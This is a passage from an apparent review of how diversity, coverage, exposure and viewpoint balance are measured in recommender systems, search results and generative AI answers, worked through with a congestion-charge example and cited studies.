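The comparison with filter bubbles fails most clearly when everyone gets the same answer. Suppose there are only two views of the congestion charge, A (it cuts traffic) and C (it burdens poorer drivers).

| Case | Views per user | Views across all users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Half the users see only A, half see only C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
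| 2. All users see only A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. All users see both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A test for personalisation, like the 2012 study of Google, checks whether different users get different results. It can therefore detect the filter bubble (case 1) but not the uniform narrow answer (case 2). Cases 2 and 3 both pass the test, although users in case 2 see half as much of the debate as users in case 3.

The three columns measure within-unit, total and between-unit diversity. Ecologists call these alpha, gamma and beta diversity, and use them to describe how species are spread across places. In Tuomisto (2017), *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, gamma equals alpha times beta, and beta is the effective number of units with nothing in common. The beta of 2 in case 1 means the users behave like two completely separate groups. The groups can differ in size. If 90% of users saw only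 A and 10% saw only C, alpha would still be 1, but gamma and beta would be about 1.38 because C reaches so few people.

No single column separates all three cases, but any two together do. Alpha is the same in cases 1 and 2, gamma is the same in cases 1 and 3, and beta is the same in cases 2 and 3.

The same split can be applied to models instead of users. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with metaphors that their 15 models wrote on twelve topics. They measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between responses, so the within-model and between-model parts add up to the total instead of multiplying. Total diversity was about 0.34, with 0.19 from variety within each model and about 0.15 from differences between models. Pooling the models therefore added variety, although the responses were metaphors, not opinions on contested questions.

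Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, applied the split to opinions extracted from seven models' answers to 100 open-ended questions. The units were ways of prompting the models, such as one-off questions and simulated group discussions. To check how much difference chance alone would produce, Yao randomly divided the opinions from one way of prompting into two halves. About 30% of the clusters of similar opinions in one half had no close match in the other. Without that check, a researcher could easily mistake random variation for a real difference between systems or users.

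### What weak filter bubbles do and do not imply

Evidence that filter bubbles are weak does not rule out homogenisation. If Google personalised only about a tenth of its results, most users got largely the same results for the same query, which is compatible with both case 2 and case 3. The personalisation studies were not designed to distinguish between the two.

They also reveal little about future chatbots that adapt to each user. *Filter Babel* (2026) predicts that generative AI will take fragmentation to its extreme, "the crowd of one", in which each person lives among media made only for them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of filter bubbles from personalisation and of an opposite risk from training on everyone's combined preferences. It recommends personalisation with explicit limits to protect diversity.

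Reducing one kind of narrowing may increase the other. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between Facebook pages that 1,000 real users already followed. Without information about the user, the model favoured popular pages, which made people's choices more alike. Giving it a profile of the user cut this effect by more than half, but the chosen pages then covered a narrower range of topics for each person. The effects were small and concerned tastes, not political views. Still, they suggest that personalising a uniform answer could move users from case 2 towards case 1.

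The filter bubble debate does show the risk of assuming harm before anyone has measured it. The effects mostly turned out to be small for the average user, even though Pariser's mechanism was plausible and his examples were memorable. Homogenisation is also plausible, but in the experiment at The Washington Post, the variety of topics rose for the average reader with AI answers. It also rose slightly across the whole audience, from an effective number of 44.4 to 46.4, and readers' topics overlapped more. These changes are a move towards case 3. But Lee and colleagues measured topics rather than viewpoints, and an answer that covers transport, health and business can still argue only for A.

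## How did recommender and search researchers measure diversity, coverage and exposure?

Most measures that researchers now apply to generative answers were designed for lists, such as ten recommended films or a page of search results. Each measure captures some differences between lists but not others, so two measures can rank the same lists in opposite orders.

To see how they work, suppose a news site responds to the congestion charge question with a list of ten articles, each arguing for one viewpoint.

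| Viewpoint | Articles in list 1 | Articles in list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, it cuts traffic and pollution | 4 | 8 |
| B. Yes, if the money funds public transport | 2 | 2 |
| C. No, it burdens poorer drivers | 2 | 0 |
| D. No, it hurts shops | 1 | 0 |
| E. Close streets to through traffic instead | 1 | 0 |

### Counting viewpoints and their shares

The simplest measure is the number of viewpoints present, which is 5 for list 1 and 2 for list 2. Search researchers usually divide this count by the number of known possibilities and call the result subtopic recall:

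subtopic recall = distinct subtopics in the list / all known subtopics

In search research, a subtopic is often one meaning of an ambiguous query (the animal or the car, for "jaguar") or one aspect of a broad one. If the subtopics are viewpoints, subtopic recall equals viewpoint coverage, here 100% and 40%. It doesn't measure how much space each viewpoint gets. A list with 96 articles for viewpoint A and one for each of the others would also score 100%.

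The effective number does take account of shares. If pᵢ is the share of articles that argue for viewpoint i, the entropy of the list is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number is e to the power H. Entropy is higher when there are more viewpoints and when their shares are more equal, but its units are hard to interpret. Five equally common viewpoints have an entropy of 1.61 and ten have 2.30. Taking the exponential turns these back into 5 and 10.

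The shares in list 1 are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so its entropy is 1.47 and its effective number is about 4.35. List 2 has an entropy of 0.50 and an effective number of about 1.65. In other words, list 1 is nearly as varied as a list with five equally common views, and list 2 is less varied than an even split between two. The effective number reveals nothing about which views are present, or how different they are. (In a small sample it also tends to come out too low, because rare views are easy to miss.)

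The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures only how unequal the shares are. Sort the shares of the n viewpoints from smallest to largest and call the k-th one p₍ₖ₎. In a version common in recommender research,

G = Σ (2k − n − 1) p₍ₖ₎ / (n − 1)

The Gini index is 0 if all shares are equal and 1 if one viewpoint has everything, so a lower score means more diversity. List 1 scores 0.35 and list 2 scores 0.90. The score also depends on whether the researcher counts viewpoints missing from the list. Five articles for A and five for B have a Gini index of 0 if only A and B are counted, and 0.75 if all five viewpoints are. The effective number of viewpoints is 2 either way, because a viewpoint with no articles adds nothing to the entropy.

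### Adding the distance between items

To use any of these measures, someone has to sort the articles into viewpoints. Recommender researchers more often skip this step and measure how different the items are from one another. Barry Smyth and Paul McClave proposed such a measure in 2001, and Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and colleagues popularised its mirror image, intra-list similarity, in a 2005 study of book recommendations. According to Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, it is probably the most common diversity measure in the field. Intra-list distance is the average distance between all pairs of items in a list of n:

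ILD = Σ d(i, j) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all i ≠ j

Researchers can choose any distance d, for example one based on film genres, recipe ingredients or the text of articles. The simplest choice here is 0 for two articles with the same viewpoint and 1 for two with different viewpoints. Ten articles form 45 pairs. List 1 has 37 pairs with different viewpoints, so its intra-list distance is 37/45, or 0.82. List 2 has 16 such pairs, so its distance is 0.36.

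Intra-list distance can favour polarised lists when distances are graded. Suppose a researcher instead scores each article from 0 (strongly for the charge) to 1 (strongly against) and uses the gap between two articles' scores as their distance. A list with five articles at each extreme has an intra-list distance of 0.56. A list with two articles at each of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has only 0.44, although it covers the whole range. A system tuned to maximise intra-list distance could therefore leave out articles near the middle of the scale.

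In 2007 Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, separated diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how equal their shares are) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The viewpoint count measures variety, the Gini index measures balance, and the effective number combines the two. None of them includes disparity. An index that the statistician C. R. Rao had proposed in 1982 combines all three:

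Q = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between viewpoints i and j, and Q is the expected distance between two articles picked at random with replacement. If two viewpoints are 0.5 apart when they share a stance and 1 apart when they don't, with E counted as "against", Rao's index is 0.61 for list 1 and 0.16 for list 2.

List 2 scores so low partly because A and B both favour the charge. If its two articles for B argued for C instead, its effective number would still be 1.65, but Rao's index would double to 0.32. The disadvantage of Rao's index is that someone has to choose the distances. Treating E as close to C and D is questionable, for example, since people who want to close streets to cars may have more in common with those who hold A.

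### Looking across everything a system shows

A recommender can give each person a varied list and still show everyone the same few items. Catalogue coverage is the usual check on this:

catalogue coverage = distinct items shown to anyone / all items the system could show

If the site has 200 articles on the congestion charge and gives every reader list 1, its catalogue coverage is 10/200, or 5%. Giving every reader list 2 also yields 5%, because catalogue coverage depends on how many different articles appear, not on what they argue. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) points out that a recommender can also score very well by picking items at random, and proposes counting only items that at least one person clicked on.

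In a coverage measure, an article that one reader saw once counts as much as an article that a million readers saw. Researchers therefore often calculate the Gini index of how many times the system recommended each item across all users. This index is close to 1 if everyone gets the same suggestions from a large catalogue.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) places items on a numerical scale of genres and measures two kinds of diversity. Inter-user diversity is how much users differ from each other, measured as the variance of their averages. Intra-user diversity is the variety within each user's consumption, measured as the average of the users' individual variances. If every user received the same narrow answer, both would be low.

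### Taking rank into account

People pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. Suppose an editor reorders list 1 from A, B, C, D, E, A, B, C, A, A to A, A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E, so that the rarest views come last. Every score calculated so far stays the same, because the ten articles are the same. But someone who stops reading halfway down now sees four articles for A and one for B, the same mix as in list 2.

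Subtopic recall picks this up if the researcher calculates it for the top five articles only. It falls from 100% to 40%. (There are also rank-sensitive versions of intra-list distance, as Slokom, Daniil and Hollink (2024), in *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, note.)

Charles Clarke and colleagues proposed a more gradual measure in 2008, called α-nDCG. It works as follows.

1. The first article on a subtopic earns 1 point. Each later article on the same subtopic earns (1 − α) times as much as the one before it. With α = 0.5, the articles for A earn 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. An article that covers several subtopics earns points for each.
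2. Each article's points are divided by log₂(1 + j), where j is its position. First place keeps all its points, second place keeps 63% and tenth place keeps 29%.
3. The total is divided by the total for the best possible list, so that a perfect list scores 1.

If the site has at least two articles for every viewpoint, the best possible list covers all five in the first five places and again in the last five. List 1 scores 0.95 in its first order and 0.84 with the rare views last. List 2 scores 0.61 even in its best order, which is A, B, A, B and then A to the end.

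Exposure is the part of this calculation that concerns attention alone. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of an item d as

Exposure(d) = Σ P(d is in position j) × vⱼ, summed over all positions j

where vⱼ is the fraction of users who look at position j. The probability is there because a system may vary its ranking from one user to the next. For a fixed ranking, an item's exposure is simply the v of its position. In their experiments they set v to 1/log(1 + j), the same discount as in α-nDCG, and noted that real data on attention could replace it.

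Moving the rare views to the end of list 1 raises the share of total exposure that goes to A's articles from 43% to 56%. The combined share of D and E falls from 18% to 13%. An effective number of viewpoints calculated from these shares falls from 4.19 to 3.50.

| Measure | List 1 | List 1, rare views last | List 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints present | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Effective number | 4.35 | 4.35 | 1.65 |
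| Gini index (lower is more equal) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Intra-list distance (0 or 1 per pair) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Rao's index | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Catalogue coverage | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Subtopic recall, top five | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| α-nDCG | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| A's share of exposure | 43% | 56% | 77% |

### Fair exposure is a different aim from diversity

Singh and Joachims were concerned with what a ranking owes to the people and items in it. In their main example, an employer sees six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Their average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less, for a difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper says 30% less, which seems to be the difference between the two averages.)

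They describe three standards of fairness. Demographic parity gives each group the same average exposure. Their disparate treatment constraint makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance, and their disparate impact constraint makes each group's expected click rate proportional to its average relevance. They then search for the most useful ranking that meets the chosen standard. In a near-identical version of the job example, demographic parity lowered the usefulness of the ranking only from 3.82 to 3.80, but the loss would be much larger if one group had little relevance to the query.

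The choice of standard can decide whether a ranking looks unfair. Singh and Joachims also ranked news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance put the second source's top article in fifth place, and demographic parity moved it up to first or second. But the disparate treatment constraint changed very little, because exposure was already almost proportional to relevance.

These standards compare the average exposure per article, so list 1 could satisfy demographic parity even if viewpoint A, with four of the ten articles, got 40% of all exposure and viewpoint E got 10%. A researcher who wants each viewpoint to get equal attention has to compare totals instead. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) describes other metrics that compare each group's exposure with a target distribution. For the congestion charge, the target might be equal shares or shares that match public support, and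 researchers can't use a formula to decide which is right.

Singh and Joachims stress that fairness and diversity have different purposes, even though both tend to produce more varied rankings. Search researchers diversify results to help the user, who may have typed "jaguar" to find the car rather than the animal, or may not want the same information twice. Fairness treats the ranked items as entitled to exposure in their own right. The worry about generative answers involves both, since the resident may want to know all the arguments and the shopkeepers may want their views to be heard.

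### The measures can disagree

Researchers usually measure the distance between texts with embeddings, the numerical representations behind the cosine similarity scores in the Artificial Hivemind debate. Suppose one opinion piece is headed "A fee on cars will clean up the air in the centre" and another "Charge motorists at rush hour and our children will breathe fewer fumes". They share few words, so an embedding model might put them 0.4 apart. A person sorting them by viewpoint would put both under A. Ten such articles would have an intra-list distance of 0.4 and an effective number of 1.

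Sentences that contradict each other can also be close together. "The charge will help shops" and "The charge will hurt shops" differ by one word and might be only 0.1 apart. The distances in these examples are made up, but Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem with the real texts they used, which were metaphors about time.

The same formula can rank systems in opposite orders if the researcher changes what counts as a difference. In *Informfully Recommenders*, Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025) tested news recommenders on MIND, a set of English-language articles and reading histories from Microsoft News. They calculated intra-list distance once from the articles' categories, such as sport or finance, and once from the political parties that the articles mention.

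| Method for choosing 20 articles | Distance by category | Distance by party |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.861 | 0.251 |
| NPA, a neural recommender, re-ranked during a simulated session | 0.436 | 0.637 |

Random choice produced the most varied lists by category but some of the least varied by party, presumably because most news articles mention no party. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that random choice produces more diversity than any of the recommenders.

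Distance by party is closer to viewpoint diversity, but still a rough stand-in. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, propose a news recommender in *D-RDW* and acknowledge that they use party mentions as a proxy for viewpoints. An article can mention a party to attack it, and opponents of the congestion charge from the same party may hold C or D. The researchers also calculated several measures based on theories of democracy, which compare a list with the available pool of articles or with the user's reading history.

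### Scores match what people notice only some of the time

A list with a higher diversity score may not be more diverse in any way that matters to readers if they don't notice the difference. Jesse and colleagues tested whether people notice such differences in four studies with 531 participants who passed attention checks. Each participant saw three lists of seven films or recipes and rated each list's diversity from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated similarity from either patterns in other users' ratings or descriptions of the items.

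| Items, and basis of the similarity score | Rating of the most diverse list by score | Middle list | Least diverse list | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, users' ratings | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes, users' ratings | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Films, genres | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes, ingredients and instructions | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

(These are the lists that a recommender produced. The first two studies also included other lists, such as one made up of Batman films, which participants rated at 2.37.)

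Each method worked for one kind of item but not for the other. Participants named genre most often as their reason for calling films similar, but the score based on genre alone did not significantly match their ratings. Participants did not distinguish the most diverse list from the middle one in any of the four studies. The two studies that used item descriptions had fewer than 60 participants each, so they could have missed a modest effect.

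Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, found much the same with films and books. They showed participants several lists at once, generated from each person's tastes, and asked them to rank the lists by diversity. People usually recognised the more diverse list when the difference was large, but their accuracy fell quickly as the difference shrank. Even when the difference was largest, they often disagreed with the diversity scores.

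People's judgements are not random. Jesse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants agreed unanimously about 62% of film pairs, while the best of three algorithms reached a precision of only 0.55. They also cite a 2021 study by Starke and colleagues, which found that similarity scores matched people's judgements much less well for news than for films or recipes. Such scores may also be poor at detecting differences in viewpoint, because two articles about the same event can share most of their vocabulary but reach opposite conclusions.

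Jesse and colleagues found that the order of items made no detectable difference to perceived diversity, although earlier research with longer lists had suggested it might. This doesn't show that rank is irrelevant to exposure, because participants had to say how familiar they were with every item and so could not stop halfway down the list, as a real reader might.

Perceived diversity is also a poor standard for viewpoints because people can't notice the absence of a view they have never heard of. A list that feels diverse may still cover few viewpoints, so researchers need to measure perceived diversity and viewpoint coverage separately.

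### Practitioners mean different things by diversity

In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who worked on recommender systems at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. They chose these organisations partly because they expected the three to have fairly settled and similar ideas about diversity. They also asked each interviewee to choose a diverse set of five items from a list of 15 and explain the choices aloud.

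Nearly all of them tried to vary the category or topic, which is also what most technical measures capture. Beyond that, they differed widely. Some wanted variety in the age, ethnicity or gender of the people who made an item or appeared in it. For others, diversity meant that every user could find something that suited them, or that users saw things outside their usual interests. Some called a single item diverse because it featured a minority. They sometimes wanted less variety, for example in how long a book takes to read or in the quality of news articles.

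One interviewee at the broadcaster distinguished between giving different people different recommendations and showing each person several perspectives on a topic, and said that among colleagues "those two things kind of mix". The first is inter-user diversity and the second is closer to intra-user diversity, so measuring one can't show whether a system has achieved the other.

The interviewees were mostly white men, and the items on offer may have influenced which kinds of diversity came to mind, so we can't tell from the study how common each meaning is. But people who shared a broad public mission still disagreed about what to measure, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition is unlikely. They recommend that each organisation state what it means by diversity in its own system.

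Their distinction between diversity across items and diversity within an item is especially useful for generative answers. A generative answer is a single item, so any variety it offers has to be within it. Most measures concern diversity across items, but some interviewees looked for it within an item, for example in an episode of a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. The news organisation tried to include several perspectives in each article.

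### From a list to a single text

Some of the measures apply to a single text with little change, while others require many answers or a new model of how people read.

| Measure | Can it be applied to one written answer? |
|---|---|
| Viewpoints present, subtopic recall | Yes, given a reference set |
| Effective number, Gini index, Rao's index | Yes, after dividing the text into parts and assigning each part to a viewpoint |
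| Intra-list distance | Yes, between the parts of the text, with the same problem of wording |
| α-nDCG, exposure | Only with evidence of how attention falls through a text |
| Catalogue coverage, Gini index across users | No, they need many answers |

The rank-based measures are the hardest to transfer to generative answers. They usually discount lower positions by a convention meant for ranked results. A researcher could apply the same discount to successive sentences in a text, but there is no reason to expect attention to fall in the same way through three paragraphs of prose. A bold heading or a closing recommendation might get more attention than the sentences before it.

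For measures based on shares, it is hard to decide what to count. A list is already divided into articles, but a text can be divided into words, sentences or claims. Suppose a 200-word answer spends 180 words making six claims in support of A, then mentions B, C, D and E in five words each. Its viewpoint coverage is 100%. If the researcher counts words, A has a share of 90% and the effective number is 1.59, slightly below that of list 2. If the researcher counts claims, with one each for B, C, D and E, A's share is 60% and the effective number is 3.41.

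## How were these measures tied to democratic aims and to viewpoints?

Recommender researchers built most diversity measures to work equally well for news, films, music and online dating. This is a weakness for news, because a list of articles can become more varied without becoming more politically varied. Besides the MIND results, Heitz and colleagues report an example from EB-NeRD, a set of articles and reading histories from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Ranking three standard neural recommenders by variety of category gave the reverse of their order by variety of political parties, although the differences by party were small.

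| Recommender | Intra-list distance by category | Intra-list distance by party |
|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.740 | 0.343 |
| NPA | 0.753 | 0.337 |
| NRMS | 0.794 | 0.326 |

General scores also have no target. More distance between articles means more variety, but how much and what kind of variety readers should get depends on what the news is for.

### Four models of democracy ask for different lists

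Natali Helberger, a media-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in 2019 that the right kind of diversity depends on which theory of democracy a news organisation follows. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which she co-wrote, turned this argument into measures. The measures are based on four theories of democracy, and the news organisation chooses among them.

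To see how the theories differ, suppose that 40% of the articles a news site could recommend on the congestion charge argue for A, 20% each for B and C, and 10% each for D and E, and that public opinion divides the same way.

- In the liberal model, people know best what they need. The list follows each reader's interests, preferred style and reading level, so a cyclist might get ten articles about bicycles and none about the charge. A diet of cat videos is acceptable if the reader chose it, although the site should still cover prominent issues, especially at election time.
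- In the participatory model, citizens have an active part to play and can't afford to ignore politics. Readers may get different articles, written at a level that suits them, but on the same topics. Views appear in proportion to their support, so ten articles would divide 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, as in list 1.
- In the deliberative model, citizens compare opposing views and try to reach agreement. Each view gets equal space in a calm, impartial tone, which means two articles for each.
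- In the critical model, the news should challenge existing power and carry voices that people seldom hear, in an angry or emotional tone if need be. The division might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 3.

A view that is rare in the news isn't always the view of a marginalised group. Shopkeepers (D) may belong to an association with good access to the council, while the poorer drivers in C may have nobody to speak for them. This is one reason Vrijenhoek and colleagues measure who is speaking separately from what they say.

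### The five measures

Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures in 2020.

- **Calibration** compares the list with what the reader has read before, by topic and by difficulty. If r(c) is the share of category c in the reading history and q(c) its share in the list, calibration is Σ r(c) log[r(c)/q(c)], known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two match and has no upper limit.
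- **Fragmentation** compares the lists of different readers. It is 1 minus the overlap between two lists, with more weight on the top places, averaged over pairs of readers. The researchers first group articles about the same event, so two readers who get different reports of one council vote still overlap.
- **Activation** is about emotion. Software scores each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the measure ignores the sign. It is half the difference between the average strength of emotion in the list and in the pool of available articles.
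- **Representation** compares the shares of opinions in the list with a target, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The target is the pool's own shares for the participatory model, equal shares for the deliberative model and inverted shares for the critical model.
- **Alternative voices** compares how often the list mentions people from minority groups with how often it mentions everyone else, relative to the pool. If the pool mentions 100 minority people and 900 others, and the list mentions 2 and 9, the score is (2/100)/(9/900) = 2, so minority people are twice as prominent as in the pool. (One sentence in the paper reads scores above 1 the other way round, which doesn't fit its formula.)

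The models call for different values, and some are indifferent to some measures.

| | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Same shares as the pool | Equal shares | Inverted shares |
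| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

Using the pool as the target for the participatory model assumes that the press already reflects society. If no newspaper covers E, a list without E matches the pool perfectly. The alternative voices measure has a different weakness, because an article that mentions minority people may do so only to attack them.

### RADio puts the measures on one scale

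The five measures had different ranges, and only fragmentation accounted for rank. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced all five formulas with a single distance between two distributions, P and Q. Q describes the reader's list. P describes the reading history for calibration, another reader's list for fragmentation, and the available articles for the other three measures.

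Articles near the top count for more. The article in place i has the weight wᵢ = 1/i, and the weighted share of category x is

Q\*(x) = (sum of wᵢ for articles in x) / (sum of wᵢ for all articles)

If M is the average of the two distributions, M(x) = [P(x) + Q\*(x)]/2, the score is

D = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q\*(x) log₂[Q\*(x)/M(x)] )

This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. (If P is also a ranked list, it gets the same weights.)

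Suppose half the available articles argue for A and half for C, and a reader gets three articles in the order A, A, C.

1. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 1.83.
2. A's weighted share is 1.5/1.83 = 0.82 and C's is 0.18.
3. The pool's shares are 0.5 and 0.5, so M is 0.66 for A and 0.34 for C.
4. The two sums in the formula are 0.077 and 0.090. Half of each gives a total of 0.084, and the square root is 0.29.

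If C came first and the two articles for A followed, the score would be only 0.04. Without rank weights, it would be 0.14 in either order.

The next table shows the representation score, without rank weights, of four lists of ten articles on the congestion charge. The researchers don't specify how to invert the shares, so in the last column each target share is proportional to 1 divided by the share in the pool.

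| Articles for A, B, C, D, E | Target: same as the pool | Target: equal shares | Target: inverted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 (list 1) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0, 0 (list 2) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Each of the first three lists is the best for one model of democracy. The first column also shows why a large distance from the pool is a poor sign of diversity. List 2 is further from the pool than the list that favours rare views, although it leaves out three of the five viewpoints. The 2020 paper avoided this problem by changing the target. In the 2022 paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues measured only the distance from the pool and looked for a high score under the critical model. On the MIND data, the neural recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 on representation, while a random choice of articles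 scored 0.26. The random choice therefore looked the most "critical", a conclusion the researchers called moot.

The measures also needed crude stand-ins. Mentions of political parties and politicians represented viewpoints, and anyone the software could not link to a Wikipedia page counted as a "minority voice". The formula treats all categories as equally different, so swapping one left-wing party for another counts as much as swapping it for a far-right one.

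### Tests on news data in 2025

Li and colleagues built their recommender, D-RDW, around the deliberative model. It finds candidate articles by following links in a network of readers and the articles they clicked on, then chooses 20 that match a target set by the editor. In their test on the Danish data, 15% of each list had to mention only governing parties, 15% only opposition parties, 15% both and 15% other parties, while the remaining 40% had to mention no party. This mix differed greatly from the available articles, of which 79% mentioned no party and under 1% mentioned only the opposition.

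| | Three neural recommenders | D-RDW |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between party categories (Gini index) | 0.87–0.88 | 0.25 |
| Intra-list distance by party | 0.33–0.34 | 0.79 |
| Fragmentation | 0.61–0.63 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.55–0.56 | 0.55 |

AUC is the chance that a system ranks an article the reader clicked on above one the reader did not click on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. None of these systems predicted clicks well, so it was easy for D-RDW to match the others. D-RDW's party scores are the best possible under the target because it enforces the target directly. When the researchers re-ranked the neural recommenders' output to fit the same target, the party scores were just as good. The target therefore explains most of the improvement in party balance, although D-RDW still had much lower fragmentation. The researchers have not yet tested whether readers want these lists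 or find them more diverse.

Li and colleagues treated a large distance from the pool as good because the pool was so unbalanced. Results from the same research group show that a list can score high on this distance and still be unbalanced. Heitz and colleagues re-ranked LSTUR's lists during a simulated session with a reader who mostly clicked on the top items. The re-ranked lists got a representation score of 0.73, well above D-RDW's 0.56, but their party mentions were almost as unequal as before re-ranking, with a Gini index of 0.85.

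Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used media frames, which are closer to viewpoints than party mentions are. A media frame is the angle from which an article tells a story, such as economics, morality, or crime and punishment. They used software to give each article one of 15 frames and added a setting that pushes recommendations towards or away from the frames a reader usually gets. They tested it on Brazilian and Danish news.

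| | No push | Strongest push towards different frames |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil: distance from the reader's usual frames | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Brazil: distance from the pool's frames | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Brazil: accuracy (AUC) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Denmark: distance from the reader's usual frames | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Denmark: distance from the pool's frames | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Denmark: accuracy (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.56 |

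The method did more in Brazil, but it also lowered accuracy considerably there. Danish readers had already met about 12 of the 15 frames on average, compared with about 4 for Brazilian readers, so they had few left to discover. A moderate push worked better in Denmark, raising the distance from readers' usual frames to 0.67 and lowering accuracy by only about two points. But the Danish lists moved furthest from the pool (0.74) when the system pushed readers towards their usual frames, which is another reason not to equate distance with diversity.

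The frame labels are also unreliable. The software labelled 67% of articles correctly in its American test set and 53% in a Portuguese one. It did particularly badly on "morality", "fairness and equality" and "quality of life", yet it gave one of these three labels to about 53% of the Danish articles and 40% of the Brazilian ones. Even a correct frame label captures only part of a viewpoint, because opposing claims such as "the charge will hurt shops" and "the charge will pay for itself" share an economic frame.

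### From political parties to viewpoints in search results

Search researchers came closer to measuring viewpoints directly. In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) placed documents on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). They then took measures of whether a ranking treats groups of people fairly and applied them to viewpoints instead. They considered a ranking fair if a document's viewpoint did not influence where it ranked.

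The simplest of these measures protects a single viewpoint:

nDD = (1/Z) Σ |share of the viewpoint in the top i results − its share in the whole list| / log₂(i + 1)

The sum covers every position i, and Z is the largest value the sum can take, so the score runs from 0 to 1. To handle several viewpoints at once, they proposed nDJS, which replaces the difference in shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

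The researchers tested the measures on simulated rankings of 700 labels, creating 1,000 rankings for each combination of bias level (21 in all) and number of opposing documents (180 to 300). All the measures rose with bias, but they detected a favoured viewpoint more easily than a suppressed one. The nDD score was about 0.08 with no bias and 1 when opposing documents came first, but only 0.55 to 0.85 when they came last. Within that range, it was lowest when there were fewest opposing documents, so the measure is weakest when a minority view is pushed down the ranking. The researchers recommend nDD for mild bias and a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence for severe bias.

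These measures compare the top of a list with the rest of the same list, so they can't detect a viewpoint that is missing altogether. If list 2 mixed its articles for A and B evenly from top to bottom, it would score close to 0.

Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, dealt with this by comparing the ranking with an ideal. They also added reasons to the labels. Each document gets a stance from −3 to +3 and up to seven kinds of reason (inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional and ecological). C might then be "opposing, moral" and D "opposing, economic". The ideal follows the deliberative model and has three parts:

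- The stances average out to 0.
- All seven stances are equally common.
- Within each stance, all seven kinds of reason are equally common.

The researchers measure how far the top result, the top two, the top three and so on depart from each part of the ideal. They give more weight to the top places and combine the three scores into a weighted average, nDVB, whose sign shows which side the results favour. A list containing only −3 and +3 also averages 0, so the second part of the ideal requires equal space for all seven stances. This is demanding, since two results cannot cover seven stances, and it gives extreme positions as much space as moderate ones.

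They applied the measure to results from two popular search engines on atheism, school uniforms and intellectual property, with five queries per topic. They found considerable bias, which varied in size between queries, topics and search engines. Re-ranking the same documents with existing diversification methods sharply reduced the bias, so the search engines had found a wider range of viewpoints than their top results showed. Three topics are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

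A more recent audit shows how much findings about viewpoint depend on the labels. Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026), in *Bias or Balance?*, collected the top ten Google and Bing results in Germany for 38 political statements before the 2024 European Parliament election. Five students judged whether each page agreed with the statement, disagreed or was neutral. Most pages were neutral, with a higher share on Google than on Bing, and those with a leaning were closer to left-leaning parties. But agreement between the students was slight, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.158, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Different students judged the Google and Bing pages, so some of the difference between the search engines may come from how the students judged.

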